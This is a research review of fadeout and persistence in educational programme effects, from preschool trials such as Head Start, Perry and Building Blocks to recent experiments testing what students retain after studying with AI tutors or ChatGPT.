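Hart and colleagues tested the popular theory that social and emotional skills outlast cognitive ones and carry the long-run benefits of early programmes. At 6 to 12 months, posttest effects predicted follow-up effects equally well for both kinds of skill. At one to two years, persistence rates were lower for both, and if anything cognitive effects lasted better. Social-emotional programmes had only appeared to last because their posttest effects were smaller.

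*Using experimental variation to examine the (co-)development of cognitive and social-emotional skills* (Hart, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) measured how effects persisted within the Head Start Impact Study, which randomly offered places to 4,667 three- and four-year-olds at centres run by 84 local agencies. The paper estimated the programme's effect separately for each agency, then compared effects at posttest with later effects to see whether the same agencies still had the biggest ones. About 40% of the cognitive effect persisted after one year and 30% after two. For social-emotional effects, the figure was about 20% at both follow-ups, and zero could not be ruled out.

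Part of that gap may come from how the skills were measured. The cognitive scores came mostly from direct tests of the child, while the social-emotional scores came from parent and teacher questionnaires, which had lower internal consistency. Children also get a new teacher each year, who may judge the same behaviour differently. This noise lowers the estimated persistence rate even if the child hasn't changed.

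At least one programme, Head Start REDI, is a clear exception to the pooled result. It was an enriched version of Head Start that targeted both language and social skills. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* reports that its gains in vocabulary, print knowledge and awareness of speech sounds faded after the children moved to elementary school, while its social-emotional benefits lasted to the end of elementary school. The theory can therefore hold for a particular programme, but it has little support as a general rule for predicting which effects of a tutor will last.

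### Narrow and open-ended skills

*Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* used the same dataset to compare narrow skills such as letter knowledge, which nearly everyone eventually masters, with open-ended skills such as vocabulary and comprehension. Within a year, effects on narrow skills fell from 0.44 to 0.27 SD, and effects on open-ended skills fell from 0.34 to 0.17 SD. The slope for open-ended skills was 0.23 lower, although in theory effects on these skills should last longer.

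That difference shrank to 0.08, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, once the researchers allowed for the children's ages. The programmes that measured open-ended skills had younger participants. The measures were also hard to sort. Three coders working independently all agreed on only 71% of them, and earlier studies had put parts of the same test in different categories. More than nine-tenths of the outcomes concerned reading and language, so the result is weak evidence about maths. The safest reading is that both kinds of skill fade at similar rates over the first year. The theory could still be right over a longer period, since a year may be too short for everyone to reach the ceiling on a narrow skill.

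### The preschool maths trials

*Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) examines one programme in many places, whereas meta-analyses compare very different programmes. It combines four trials of the Building Blocks curriculum, with 3,381 children in 166 schools. The original researchers had grouped similar schools before randomising them, so the new analysis could treat the 41 small groups as separate experiments. The average effect was 0.26 SD at the end of preschool and 0.10 SD a year later. The effect at the end of preschool varied widely by site, averaging 0.67 SD in Buffalo and zero in New York City.

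Every persistence rate rests on the assumption that effects fade in proportion to their size, and the variation made it possible to check this. Suppose an effect falls from 0.50 to 0.25 SD in a year. If fadeout removes a fixed amount each year, the effect will be zero a year later, and a weaker site that began at 0.20 would end its first year at −0.05. If fadeout removes a fixed share, the first effect will be about 0.13 a year later, and the weaker site would end its first year at 0.10. The Building Blocks results fitted a fixed share. The line relating later effects to posttest effects had a slope of 0.40 and passed almost exactly through zero, so groups with no effect at posttest had none later either. The constant of 0.06 found in the wider dataset did not appear here.

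The same line fitted the ten or so groups where the treated children did worse than the control children at posttest. Their deficits shrank over the following year, which suggests that harms can fade as well as benefits. This evidence is weak because each group contained about four schools, and with so few schools some negative results will occur by chance and disappear at the next test.

Effects faded faster where the control group learned more in kindergarten. If two groups of schools had the same posttest effect but the control children in one gained 0.2 SD more during kindergarten, the estimates imply that its follow-up effect would be about 0.11 SD smaller, a difference as large as the average follow-up effect. Part of this association is arithmetic, because the control group's follow-up score is used to calculate both its own gain and the programme's effect. If the control children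 happen to score well at follow-up by chance, their measured gain rises and the measured effect falls. The researchers describe their analysis as quasi-experimental and their estimates as imprecise.

Watts, Botvin and colleagues point out that, if the finding is right, developers who want lasting effects should look for places where children would not otherwise get similar teaching. That advice stops applying once every child gets the programme, because no untreated children are left to catch up.

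The treated children's progress also slowed, most of all in the groups with the largest posttest effects. Dietrichson and colleagues think the two most likely explanations for such a slowdown are that pupils cannot build on what they learned and that adults move their effort elsewhere. They stress that these have different implications for a programme's returns. If a teacher spends less time with tutored pupils and more with the rest of the class, some of the benefit has passed to the classmates, and a comparison between the two groups will understate the programme's value. Classmates gain no such benefit if the tutored pupils just cannot build on what they learned. We can't tell from the existing trials which explanation is right, because few researchers recorded what teachers and parents did afterwards.

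### Could the measuring scale produce fadeout?

All of these effects are measured in SDs, and differences in children's knowledge widen as they move through school. A programme that gives pupils a fixed amount of extra knowledge would therefore be worth fewer SDs over time, even if the pupils kept all of it. For example, a constant lead of 6 points falls from 0.50 to 0.40 SD if the SD grows from 12 points to 15. In *Knowledge, Tests, and Fadeout in Educational Interventions* (2012), Elizabeth Cascio and Douglas Staiger asked whether this could fully explain fadeout.

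Cascio and Staiger fitted a model to the correlations between pupils' scores in different grades and concluded that the spread of knowledge grows, but not enough to explain fadeout in full. The study of narrow and open-ended skills provides a more direct check. In the trials that reported SDs at posttest and follow-up, the SDs grew by between 0 and 20%. Cognitive effects in that study fell from 0.43 to 0.24 SD over the same period. Growth of 20% would reduce an effect of 0.43 SD to 0.36 SD, which is a bit more than a third of the drop. The SD would have had to grow by about 80% to produce the whole drop.

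So rescaling may well explain some of the first year's fadeout in cognitive skills, and a good part of it in a few trials. It would take much more rescaling to explain the fadeout in Building Blocks, where the SD would have to grow to 2.6 times its original size to reduce the effect size from 0.26 to 0.10.

In the Building Blocks trials, treated children generally gained fewer points in kindergarten than control children, so the gap between them also narrowed in raw scores. If the standard deviation alone had changed, both groups would have gained the same number of points after the programme ended.

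Test points may not be equal units. Going from 10 to 20 points may take more or less learning than going from 50 to 60, so stretching one part of the scale would change how fast the gap appears to close. In 2021 Sirui Wan, Timothy Bond and colleagues tested this with data from a Building Blocks trial. They applied many transformations that kept the children in the same order but changed the distances between their scores. The effect still faded under most of them. They could remove the fadeout by stretching the scale around the scores typical of first-graders and treating differences elsewhere as unimportant, but that also removed the programme's effect at the end of preschool, so there was no effect left to fade. It is therefore hard to maintain that Building Blocks had a large effect that never shrank.

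### Tests that match the lessons

How closely a test follows the lessons can matter more than its scale. Researchers have long suspected that programmes can produce large but "hollow" effects by teaching what is on the test. For example, if a tutor teaches 20 words and a vocabulary test includes all of them, treated pupils might score 5 words higher than the control group. With an SD of 10 words, that is an effect of 0.50 SD. On a general vocabulary test that included only one of the 20 words, the same pupils would be ahead by about a quarter of a word, which is too small a difference for a trial of normal size to detect.

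Over the next year the control group meets most of the 20 words in ordinary lessons, and the tutored group's lead falls to 1 word, or 0.10 SD. The matched test shows a large effect followed by steep fadeout, and the general test shows no effect at either point. Both results are accurate, but the tutor brought forward only a small amount of learning, which looked like a large gain in vocabulary on the matched test.

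The pooled analyses require the same test at posttest and follow-up, which rules out a false fadeout from switching tests, but a test that was too close to the lessons at posttest is still too close a year later. None of the features that Watts and colleagues examined describes how closely the tests matched the lessons, so the match could explain some of the variation that the twelve features could not. Trials in which a tutor's developers write the test from its own lessons deserve particular caution. Their posttest effects will tend to be large, so the line fitted to the pooled trials would predict a large absolute loss even before allowing for the match.

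### Predicting an AI tutor's effect a year later

No programme in the pooled data began after 2013, so none used an AI tutor. The most similar evidence comes from five comparisons of computer-assisted teaching, mostly in reading, with 28 to 74 children each. Participants were no older than 14 when they joined, so the data don't cover sixth-formers or university students. Only one programme aimed to improve learning skills, the kind of outcome that offloading would damage.

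The trials still give a starting point, because effects faded in nearly every kind of programme that anyone has followed, and it would take good evidence to show that a new kind of tutor is an exception. For a tutor with a posttest effect of 0.20 SD, the fitted line predicts 0.46 × 0.20 + 0.06, or about 0.15 SD, within a year. Both the constant and the slope varied between studies, the constant with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the two vary independently and are roughly normally distributed, about two-thirds of programmes with this posttest effect would end up between 0.03 and 0.27 SD, a range that includes both no fading and a fall to 0.05, and nearly all would end up between −0.08 and 0.39.

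For smaller effects, the prediction depends mostly on which set of trials one trusts. In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, the effect was about 0.07 SD per school year. From this, the line from the wider dataset predicts 0.09 SD after the sessions stop, which would mean that the effect grows, but about two-thirds of that 0.09 comes from the doubtful constant. The Building Blocks line, whose constant is close to zero, predicts 0.03 SD. The lower figure seems more believable for a maths programme in ordinary schools, but a trial would need a very large sample to distinguish either figure from zero.

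A tutor could still have been worthwhile even if its effect on scores faded. Hart and colleagues found effects of about 0.04 SD on adult outcomes in programmes whose earlier effects had mostly faded.

After a trial of an AI tutor, any pupil with a phone can use a general chatbot. By contrast, when an older programme such as a phonics course ended, the treated children stopped getting it and the control children usually had no way to start. The Head Start study was a partial exception, because treated and control families in its younger group could both apply for a place the following year. If control pupils start studying with a chatbot after an AI tutoring trial, the gap could close faster than in any of the older trials. If the tutored pupils have got into the habit and use chatbots more than the others do, the gap might last because of that continued use, even if they retained nothing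 from the original lessons. The persistence rates in this literature are based on the assumption that the treatment stopped, so a follow-up of an AI tutor can only be compared with them if the researchers record how much AI both groups used after the trial.

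## Long follow-ups in which faded effects return

Few of the outcomes in the pooled trials were measured more than four years after posttest, and those few were all test or questionnaire scores. They can't show whether a child later finished school, found work or stayed out of prison. Researchers have followed the children from a few programmes long enough to find out, and four of these programmes are the usual evidence that a faded effect can come back.

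| Programme | At the end | In between | In adulthood | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry Preschool | Higher IQ | No IQ effect by third grade | More graduation, less crime | Reemergence |
| Head Start (siblings) | Higher test scores | Test-score gains faded | Better on an index of adult outcomes | Reemergence, if the comparison is fair |
| Tennessee class sizes | Higher kindergarten scores | Gains faded by middle school | More college | Reemergence |
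| Boston preschool | No tests | No effect on scores in grades 3 to 10 | More college | Unknown |

The "at the end" column is what separates reemergence from a sleeper effect.

### Perry Preschool

In the 1960s the Perry Preschool Project randomly assigned 123 three- and four-year-olds from disadvantaged American families to a preschool programme or a control group. For two years the treated children had 12 hours of teaching a week, and staff visited each home for two hours a week, according to *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*. The designers mainly hoped to raise IQ, and at first they did, but the effect was close to zero by third grade.

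At ages seven to nine, however, the treated children had fewer behaviour problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. More of them later finished high school. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2022) puts the difference in completion rates at 16.5 percentage points, using counts from a follow-up at age 40. The Hamilton Project's *Long Term Impact of Head Start Program* puts it at 20 points.

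This is reemergence only in a loose sense, since IQ itself never recovered. It may not be a return at all, because James Heckman and colleagues traced most of the adult benefits to improved behaviour, which was still there after the IQ gain most people were watching had faded.

### Head Start

The best-known evidence on Head Start comes from Deming (2009), *Early Childhood Intervention and Life-Cycle Skill Development*, which used a national survey rather than a trial to compare children who had attended with siblings who had not. The test-score gains faded, but as young adults the Head Start children were 0.23 SD ahead on an index of outcomes. That is about 80% of the effect of model programmes such as Perry, and a third of the gap between children from middle-income and low-income families.

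Siblings share parents, but the parents chose which child to send to Head Start, so the siblings may have differed in other ways. Slate Star Codex's *Preschool* (2018), a blog review of this research, suggests that a family might pay for private preschool for a favourite child, or might send one child to Head Start while poor and the next one elsewhere once it had more money. Deming looked for such differences by comparing the siblings on thirty earlier characteristics, including family income and health, but this check could not cover anything the survey didn't measure.

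A reanalysis with ten more years of data also casts doubt on the result. Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect on the original group's earnings and mixed effects on their other adult outcomes. Among children born later, the estimated effects of Head Start were mostly negative, and for all the children combined they were generally close to zero.

### The Tennessee class-size experiment

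From 1985 to 1989, Project STAR in Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to a small class, a regular class or a regular class with a teacher's aide, from kindergarten to third grade. *The effect of smaller classes on infection-related school absence*, a reanalysis of its attendance records, reports more than 10,000 children in nearly 1,000 classrooms.

*Early childhood interventions* (2015), by the National Council on Teacher Quality, summarises two later papers on these pupils. Small classes raised kindergarten scores, but the gain faded by middle school. As adults, the small-class pupils were more likely to have gone to college. Because the gain first appeared in kindergarten, this is reemergence rather than a sleeper effect.

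One of the papers, by Raj Chetty and colleagues in 2011, also compared children who had been placed by chance in better or worse kindergarten classrooms. The researchers judged a classroom by how well a child's classmates scored at the end of the year. Children from better classrooms earned more at age 27, although their test-score advantage had faded too.

Researchers had also assessed some pupils' non-cognitive skills, such as effort and behaviour, in fourth and eighth grade, and found that gains in these skills had lasted. For a classroom one SD better than average, the test-score gain that remained in fourth grade predicted an extra $40 of income at age 27, and the non-cognitive gain predicted an extra $139. Both figures rely on correlations between childhood measures and later income, so they suggest a mechanism but don't prove it.

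### The Boston preschool lotteries

Boston's public preschools had more applicants than places, and the district broke ties by lottery. Gray-Lobe and colleagues followed more than 4,000 children who applied at age four between 1997 and 2003. An offer of a place made a child 65 percentage points more likely to attend and 5.4 points more likely to start college on time. If an offer helps only by getting a child to attend, the effect of attending is 5.4/0.65, or about 8.3 points. Among children without an offer, 46% started college on time.

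Attending preschool made pupils 8.5 percentage points more likely to take the SAT, a college entrance exam, and 6 points more likely to graduate from high school. But it had no detectable effect on state test scores in any grade from third to tenth. The estimated effects averaged 0.005 SD in maths and 0.029 SD in English.

Nobody tested these children during preschool, so we can't tell whether an early gain had faded or had never existed. Later Boston applicants did gain during preschool but lost their lead by third grade. That suggests the earlier children's gains had also faded before reemerging, but the district overhauled its curriculum and teacher training between the two groups.

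Behaviour is the best candidate for a sleeper effect. On an index of suspensions, truancy, absences and juvenile custody, the effect of preschool was almost exactly zero in middle school and 0.17 SD in high school. Preschool seemed to reduce juvenile custody by 1 percentage point, but that result looks fragile because only about 15 of the pupils without an offer (0.7%) were ever in custody. Nobody recorded the children's behaviour at age five, so here too an early improvement could have appeared and then faded.

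Researchers did not see an effect vanish and then return on the same outcome in any of these cases. Fast Track comes closer. This programme gave several years of behavioural and academic help to a random subset of first-grade boys with conduct problems. Bailey and colleagues report that the boys' behaviour improved in elementary school, that most of the benefits had disappeared by middle or high school except among the highest-risk boys, and that some reappeared when the boys were in their mid-twenties.

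### Twenty-nine programmes followed into adulthood

Famous cases are a poor guide to how common a pattern is, because surprising results are more likely to become famous. Hart and colleagues therefore searched for every American randomised trial that tested a programme ending before high school and measured both children's skills at posttest and their outcomes as adults. From 7,201 abstracts, they found 29 programmes in 25 studies, with 179 posttest effects and 497 adult effects.

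The programmes include nurse home visits, reading remediation, charter middle schools and drug prevention, as well as Perry and Project STAR. They lasted about two years on average. The adult measurements came about 14 years after posttest on average, and 49 years at most.

| Method | Posttest | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average per programme (SD) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
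| Every outcome separately (SD) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Programmes with data | 29 | 18 | 13 | 29 |

The first method is safer because it stops a programme with dozens of reported outcomes from dominating the result. By either method, the adult effect is no larger than the effect one to two years after the programme ended. The average programme's effect therefore shrank and stayed small, with no later rebound. An effect of 0.04 SD corresponds to an increase of a little over 2 percentage points in college enrolment.

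Hart and colleagues then asked whether programmes with bigger posttest effects also had bigger adult effects. Their fitted line was:

average adult effect = 0.03 + 0.13 × average posttest effect

A programme with a posttest effect of 0.20 SD has a predicted adult effect of 0.056 SD, and doubling the posttest effect raises the prediction only to 0.082 SD. This weak relationship depends on Perry, which had the largest average effect both at posttest and in adulthood. The slope is 0.13 with all programmes included, 0.04 without Perry, and 0.21 without Higher Achievement, an after-school programme for middle schoolers. None of these slopes is distinguishable from zero.

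The slope is probably weak partly because the data are so mixed. The average for a drug-prevention programme might combine refusal skills at posttest with employment at 25. Noise in the posttest averages flattens the slope further. For high school completion alone, which 12 programmes measured, the slope was 0.36, but that estimate is also imprecise. Effects one to two years after the programme were more closely related to adult effects, but only 13 programmes had measured them.

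### Two reading programmes outside America

Two recent trials of early reading programmes, in South Africa and Uganda, have followed pupils to about the end of primary school, which is too early to measure adult outcomes. Both trials are much larger than the Perry Preschool study.

The South African programme gave teachers of grades 1 to 3 lesson plans, reading materials and monthly visits from a coach, to improve how they taught reading in Setswana, the pupils' home language. *Fadeout and growth*, by Stern, Jukes and colleagues, tested 1,401 pupils in 124 schools four years after the programme ended, when most were in grade 7. The programme had raised literacy by 0.24 SD after two years, and Setswana literacy was still 0.17 SD higher in grade 7. Between grades 4 and 7, the effect on basic reading skills shrank by 45%. Over the same years, the effect on English grew, especially on written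 comprehension, although the programme had not prioritised English.

*Reading for Life* (Buhl-Wiggers, Kerwin and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a Ugandan programme that trained teachers to teach reading in the local language, Leblango, in the first three grades. A public lottery assigned 128 schools to the full programme, a cheaper version or a control group. In the preliminary results, the effects five years after the programme ended are unusually large.

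| Subject | Effect after three years of the programme (SD) | Effect five years later (SD) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leblango | 1.3 | 0.71 | 55% |
| English | 0.7 | 0.55 | 79% |

This persistence is partly due to control pupils catching up slowly. The researchers equate the remaining Leblango lead with 4.4 years of ordinary schooling, which implies that control pupils gain only about 0.16 SD a year, far less than American kindergartners do.

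But slow catch-up can't fully explain the results, because the English lead faded less even though it equals only 1.5 years of schooling. A likely reason is that Ugandan schools switch from the local language to English after grade 3, so the pupils kept using their English. Most South African schools make the same switch in grade 4, which might also be why the English effect grew there. If so, a skill lasts better when later lessons depend on it.

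Neither trial shows reemergence or a sleeper effect, because the effects never disappeared. The treated Ugandan pupils were no better at maths than the control group. Fewer than 1% of the children had reached secondary school, so it is too soon to know whether reading better will change their lives. Both studies also lost many pupils. The Ugandan researchers could not test a quarter of those they looked for, and the South African team tested only a little over half of the original sample in the two groups it compared.

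### Reasons for doubt, and some replies

Perry's sample is so small that its effect on graduation is estimated imprecisely. The standard error is 8.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 33 points. Preschool was rarer in the 1960s, and *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* notes that benefits are often smaller in recent trials, where many control children also attend preschool.

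Larger studies, however, point the same way. Gray-Lobe and colleagues pooled their results with those from Perry, another small trial called Abecedarian and three non-randomised studies of Head Start. On average, preschool raised high school graduation by 3.8 percentage points and college attendance by 6.4, and results varied between studies no more than would be expected by chance. But the pooled figures use Deming's original estimates rather than the less favourable ones from Pages and colleagues.

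A second problem is the number of outcomes. The studies that Hart and colleagues collected reported 16 adult outcomes on average but only 6 at posttest. If a programme has no effect and researchers test 16 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have a 33% chance of finding at least one significant benefit. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers that chance, but researchers can also try different subgroups and ages, which raises it.

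Michael Anderson examined this problem in 2008 by reanalysing Perry, Abecedarian and a third early trial with a correction for multiple tests. He found lasting benefits for girls but none for boys. He also found only weak support for the claim that Perry reduced crime among boys, though that reduction had made up a large part of the programme's estimated value to the public. He noted that analyses of Perry had used different sets of outcomes and from 60 to 120 children.

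Heckman and colleagues replied in 2010 with an analysis that allowed for flaws in how Perry had assigned children to groups, and found significant benefits for both sexes. The disagreement is hard to settle with 123 children. In Boston, with a far larger sample, preschool raised boys' graduation rate by 16 points and did not detectably change girls', the opposite of Anderson's pattern. I would not trust any account of these programmes that depends on which sex gained.

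Selective reporting makes this worse. A trial of average size in Hart and colleagues' collection can reliably detect an adult effect only if it is at least about 0.21 SD, five times the average they found. If researchers mostly publicise significant results, the effects people hear about will be far too large. Hart and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by calculating effects from tables and appendices, including effects the original researchers had never discussed, which is probably one reason their average is so small. Some of their statistical tests for remaining bias suggested that the adult effects were overstated, but one suggested they were understated.

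Researchers may also follow only the programmes that looked promising. The South African trial had three versions of the programme, and the team openly limited the grade 7 paper to coaching, which had worked best. Hart and colleagues checked for this kind of selection and found that posttest effects in their 29 programmes were, if anything, smaller than in the wider set of trials (0.15 against 0.20 SD). This is only partly reassuring, because three-quarters of their posttest outcomes were social or emotional. Effects on those outcomes tend to be smaller, so the programmes could still be the best of their kind.

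Some apparent sleeper effects may exist only because nobody measured the skill that led to the later benefit. Behaviour could have led to the later benefits in Perry and Tennessee. For Head Start, Brookings' *The Long Term Impact of the Head Start Program* reports a gain of 0.15 SD in self-control, although this estimate again comes from comparing siblings. But this explanation can be used to defend any result, because there is always another skill that nobody measured. The pooled trials also give it little support, since posttest effects on social and emotional skills predicted adult effects no better than effects on cognitive skills did.

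The simplest objection is that many effects never went away. A test-score effect of 0.02 SD that isn't significant and a college effect of 0.05 SD that is significant could be the same small effect measured with error, rather than an effect that disappeared and returned. In Boston, the test results rule out effects above 0.12 SD in maths and 0.14 SD in English, while the effects on ever attending college and graduating from high school are about 0.11 SD and 0.12 SD. A steady benefit of around 0.1 SD would fit all of these results. The effects on starting college on time and behaviour in high school, both about 0.17 SD, fit less well, but their margins of error are wide enough to include 0.1 SD.

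### Two errors an evaluator can make

It is a mistake to write off a programme because its effect on test scores faded, since fading is weak evidence about effects in adult life. Judging Boston's preschools by scores from third to tenth grade would have meant closing a programme that sent more children to college. For a programme that raised skills at first, the best single guess is an adult effect of about 0.04 SD, which could justify a cheap programme but probably not an expensive one.

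The opposite error is to excuse a failed programme by hoping for a sleeper effect. Tennessee's state preschool programme (separate from its class-size experiment) raised scores modestly in a randomised trial, but the gain faded, and by sixth grade the treated children were behind the control group. Supporters can say that test scores at that age are a poor measure, which is sometimes true, as was the case in Boston. But nobody can refute them until the children are in their twenties, and they could make the same defence of a bad programme.

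Hart and colleagues' line offers little support for sleeper effects. It predicts an adult effect of 0.03 SD when the posttest effect is zero, but that 0.03 is not distinguishable from zero, and few of the 29 programmes had clearly failed at posttest, so the line is a poor guide to those that do. I'd take a predicted sleeper effect seriously only if its supporters had named in advance both the later outcome and an early change that should lead to it, and that early change had then appeared. A company whose AI tutor shows no gain on anything at posttest has no evidence of such a change.

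## Short AI experiments that test learners after the AI is removed

AI tutors are too new for anyone to have followed their users into adulthood, as researchers did with the Perry and Boston children. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which people study with AI for a lesson or a few weeks, lose access to it and then take a test. The eight experiments below gave that test anywhere from the same day to about seven weeks later. That is too soon to meet the six-month minimum for the pooled trials of older programmes, but the experiments can show whether learners keep anything without the AI.

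### Tests on the same day

The best-known same-day results on knowledge come from a maths experiment in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues. It ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, in about fifty ordinary classes at one large high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. On the unassisted exam, students who had used an open chatbot did 17% worse than the control group, while those who had used a guarded version that gave hints did about the same as the control group. Some ten-minute experiments have also tested how soon people give up without AI, but these concern motivation more than knowledge.

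The guarded version therefore prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI were too optimistic about their learning, much like the students who reread passages in the memory experiments. The 17% loss appeared too soon to be mainly due to forgetting, so whether it lasted would depend on how much of that maths came up again in later lessons.

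Over two consecutive weeks in autumn 2023, 194 Harvard physics students had one lesson with an AI tutor and one in class, covering surface tension and fluid flow. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found that the students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. The class was a demanding comparison because students there work on problems together while the teacher gives feedback, and Miller calls the course "very, very well taught" in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

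In a crossover design like this one, every learner gets both treatments in turn, which limits any follow-up. Every student had used the tutor by the end of the second week, so no untreated group remained as a comparison for later effects on motivation or study habits. Researchers could still have used a final exam to compare how well students remembered the topic they learned from the tutor and the one they learned in class.

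The Harvard researchers see the tutor as a way to introduce new material so that teachers can spend class time on advanced problems and group work. The benefit to a whole course would then depend partly on how well teachers used that time, which the experiment did not measure.

### What each kind of software tests

The Turkish and Harvard experiments tested different things, which may be why their results seem contradictory. A trial of an open chatbot measures what happens when students can use it however they like, which may include copying answers. The result depends on the students' habits and incentives as well as the software.

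A guarded tutor removes some of those choices, so a trial tests one particular set of instructions and hints. In the Turkish version, teachers supplied the hints. Other guarded tutors may do worse, because withholding answers doesn't guarantee learning. In their evidence review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Students who got the answer and an explanation straight away did better on the posttest than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints.

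The Harvard tutor was closer to a purpose-built lesson. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave it the activities students did in class and the feedback notes he had planned to use there, and instructed it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The trial compared the whole tutor-led lesson with a class, so the advantage could have come from the AI's replies, letting students work at their own pace, or both. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers have to give two groups the same lesson and leave the AI out of one.

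### Tests after a few days

Kreijkes and colleagues asked 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 to study two passages with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. According to Walker and colleagues' summary, pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it was more helpful. Every group had some study aid, so the experiment can't show whether using the chatbot was better or worse than just reading the passage.

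Heldreth and colleagues found the opposite effect, but with a different product and a weaker comparison. In their study, 58 American high-school students learned neuroscience from either a digital textbook or Learn Your Way, software that adapts a textbook to the reader and adds quizzes, feedback and prompts to review. The Learn Your Way group scored higher on an immediate test and again three to seven days later. Quizzes alone could explain much of that difference, since self-testing beat rereading in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, which used no AI. Giving the textbook group the same quizzes would have been a fairer test of the AI.

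### One week after 35 minutes with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, come closest to measuring a persistence rate. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. In each of eight time slots, they randomly assigned students to two computer rooms and then randomly chose which room could use AI. Students in that room had ChatGPT open on their screens, and about 70% of them used it. Students in the other room had Google, Wikipedia and the library's website.

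Everyone took a five-question test immediately afterwards, without AI or notes. A week later, they took an unannounced ten-question test and wrote an unannounced second essay, again without help. All but six of the 211 participants returned. It helped that they were paid $50 for attending both sessions but only $5 for attending one.

| Test | Score without AI access | Gain from AI access | Effect (SD) |
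|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| One week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 |

The persistence rate is 54% (3.9/7.2) when the effects are measured in percentage points, but 75% (0.21/0.28) in SDs. The two rates differ because the SD was about 25 points on the first test and 18 on the second. One lucky guess is worth 20 points on a five-question test, which spreads scores widely and makes the first effect look smaller in SDs.

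Neither rate is precise. The gain after a week has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 8 points (p = 0.068), so the data are consistent with both complete fadeout and no fadeout.

Cheating makes the result of the first test hard to interpret. Students in the AI rooms were 9.6 percentage points more likely to later report breaking the rules during it, and nobody broke them on the test a week later. When Contractor and Reyes leave out the students who admitted cheating, the same-day effect falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. If 0.15 SD is closer to the true effect, the effect didn't fade over the week. But dropping students after randomisation can make the groups differ in other ways, so this estimate may also be biased. A small error in the same-day effect is enough to change the apparent pattern from partial fadeout to growth.

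The essays give some support to the test results. Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but ChatGPT had written part of them. The essays the group wrote without AI a week later still scored 0.24 SD higher (p = 0.083).

Nearly everyone used the full 35 minutes allowed, so these gains are for a fixed amount of study time. Contractor and Reyes point out that many students outside a laboratory probably use AI to finish sooner, and they might then learn less in total.

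### Why comparing kinds of AI users is not a randomised comparison

In the same experiment, gains seemed to last for students who asked ChatGPT for explanations but not for those who had it do the work. A research assistant sorted the AI users by the requests in their chat logs. Of these users, 61% asked for help such as explanations, 9% had ChatGPT do the work for them, and 27% did both. The first essays of students who had ChatGPT do the work were 1.50 SD better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were 0.14 SD worse. Students who asked for explanations were 0.34 SD ahead of the control group on the first essay and 0.24 SD ahead on the second.

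The theory of offloading predicts this, but only access to AI was randomized. Students chose how to use it, so those who delegated their essays may already have differed from the others.

Suppose 100 students get a chatbot that has no effect on anyone's learning. Sixty find the topic interesting, ask the chatbot for explanations and score 70%. The other forty are bored, have it write their essays and score 50%. A control group with the same mix of students averages 62%. Comparing each chatbot group with that average would wrongly suggest that explanations raised scores by 8 points and delegation lowered them by 12.

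The groups being compared are also tiny. About 107 students had access to the AI and roughly 70% used it, so the 9% of users who only delegated were six or seven people. Contractor and Reyes call these comparisons descriptive.

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising how learners are told to use the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did so, including the Turkish and English ones. Steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them and made no clear difference in the other two. In one of those two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. The way students use AI therefore probably affects what they learn, though less than the chat logs suggest.

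### One week after an AI tutor with a mastery rule

The largest experiment, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the AI better than the others. It took place in the same Tennessee district as the Khanmigo trial, with 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8. For one class period in March 2026, pupils used NUMI, a maths practice platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions.

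Each pupil's first login triggered three random assignments. Half the pupils got an AI tutor that offered first steps and talked them through their mistakes, while the rest used the same platform without it. Half had to follow a mastery rule and answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Pupils also practised one of two topics, chosen at random.

The researchers added the mastery rule because a pupil who can skip ahead has little reason to study an explanation. They suggest that students in the Turkish experiment may have lost interest in the guarded tutor once they realised it would not give them answers.

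A week later, 6,327 of the pupils (90%) took a four-question test without AI, with two questions on each topic. Pupils who had neither the AI nor the mastery rule answered 39% of questions correctly on the topic they had practised and 34% on the other. Practice alone therefore raised scores by about 5 percentage points, which is a useful comparison for the AI's effect.

| Condition | Effect of the AI tutor on practised questions |
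|---|---|
| No mastery rule | −2 points |
| Mastery rule | +2 points |

Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The 4-point difference between them is statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted that the AI and the rule would work better together. But half of that difference comes from pupils without the rule doing slightly worse with AI, and that half is hardly a benefit of combining the two.

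The paper puts more weight on a narrower result. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor got the practised question from the first exercise right 40.2% of the time, against 37.0% without it (p = 0.065). Focusing on the first exercise is reasonable because nearly everyone reached it, while the AI slowed pupils down and fewer of them reached the second. Still, this is one marginal result among several comparisons.

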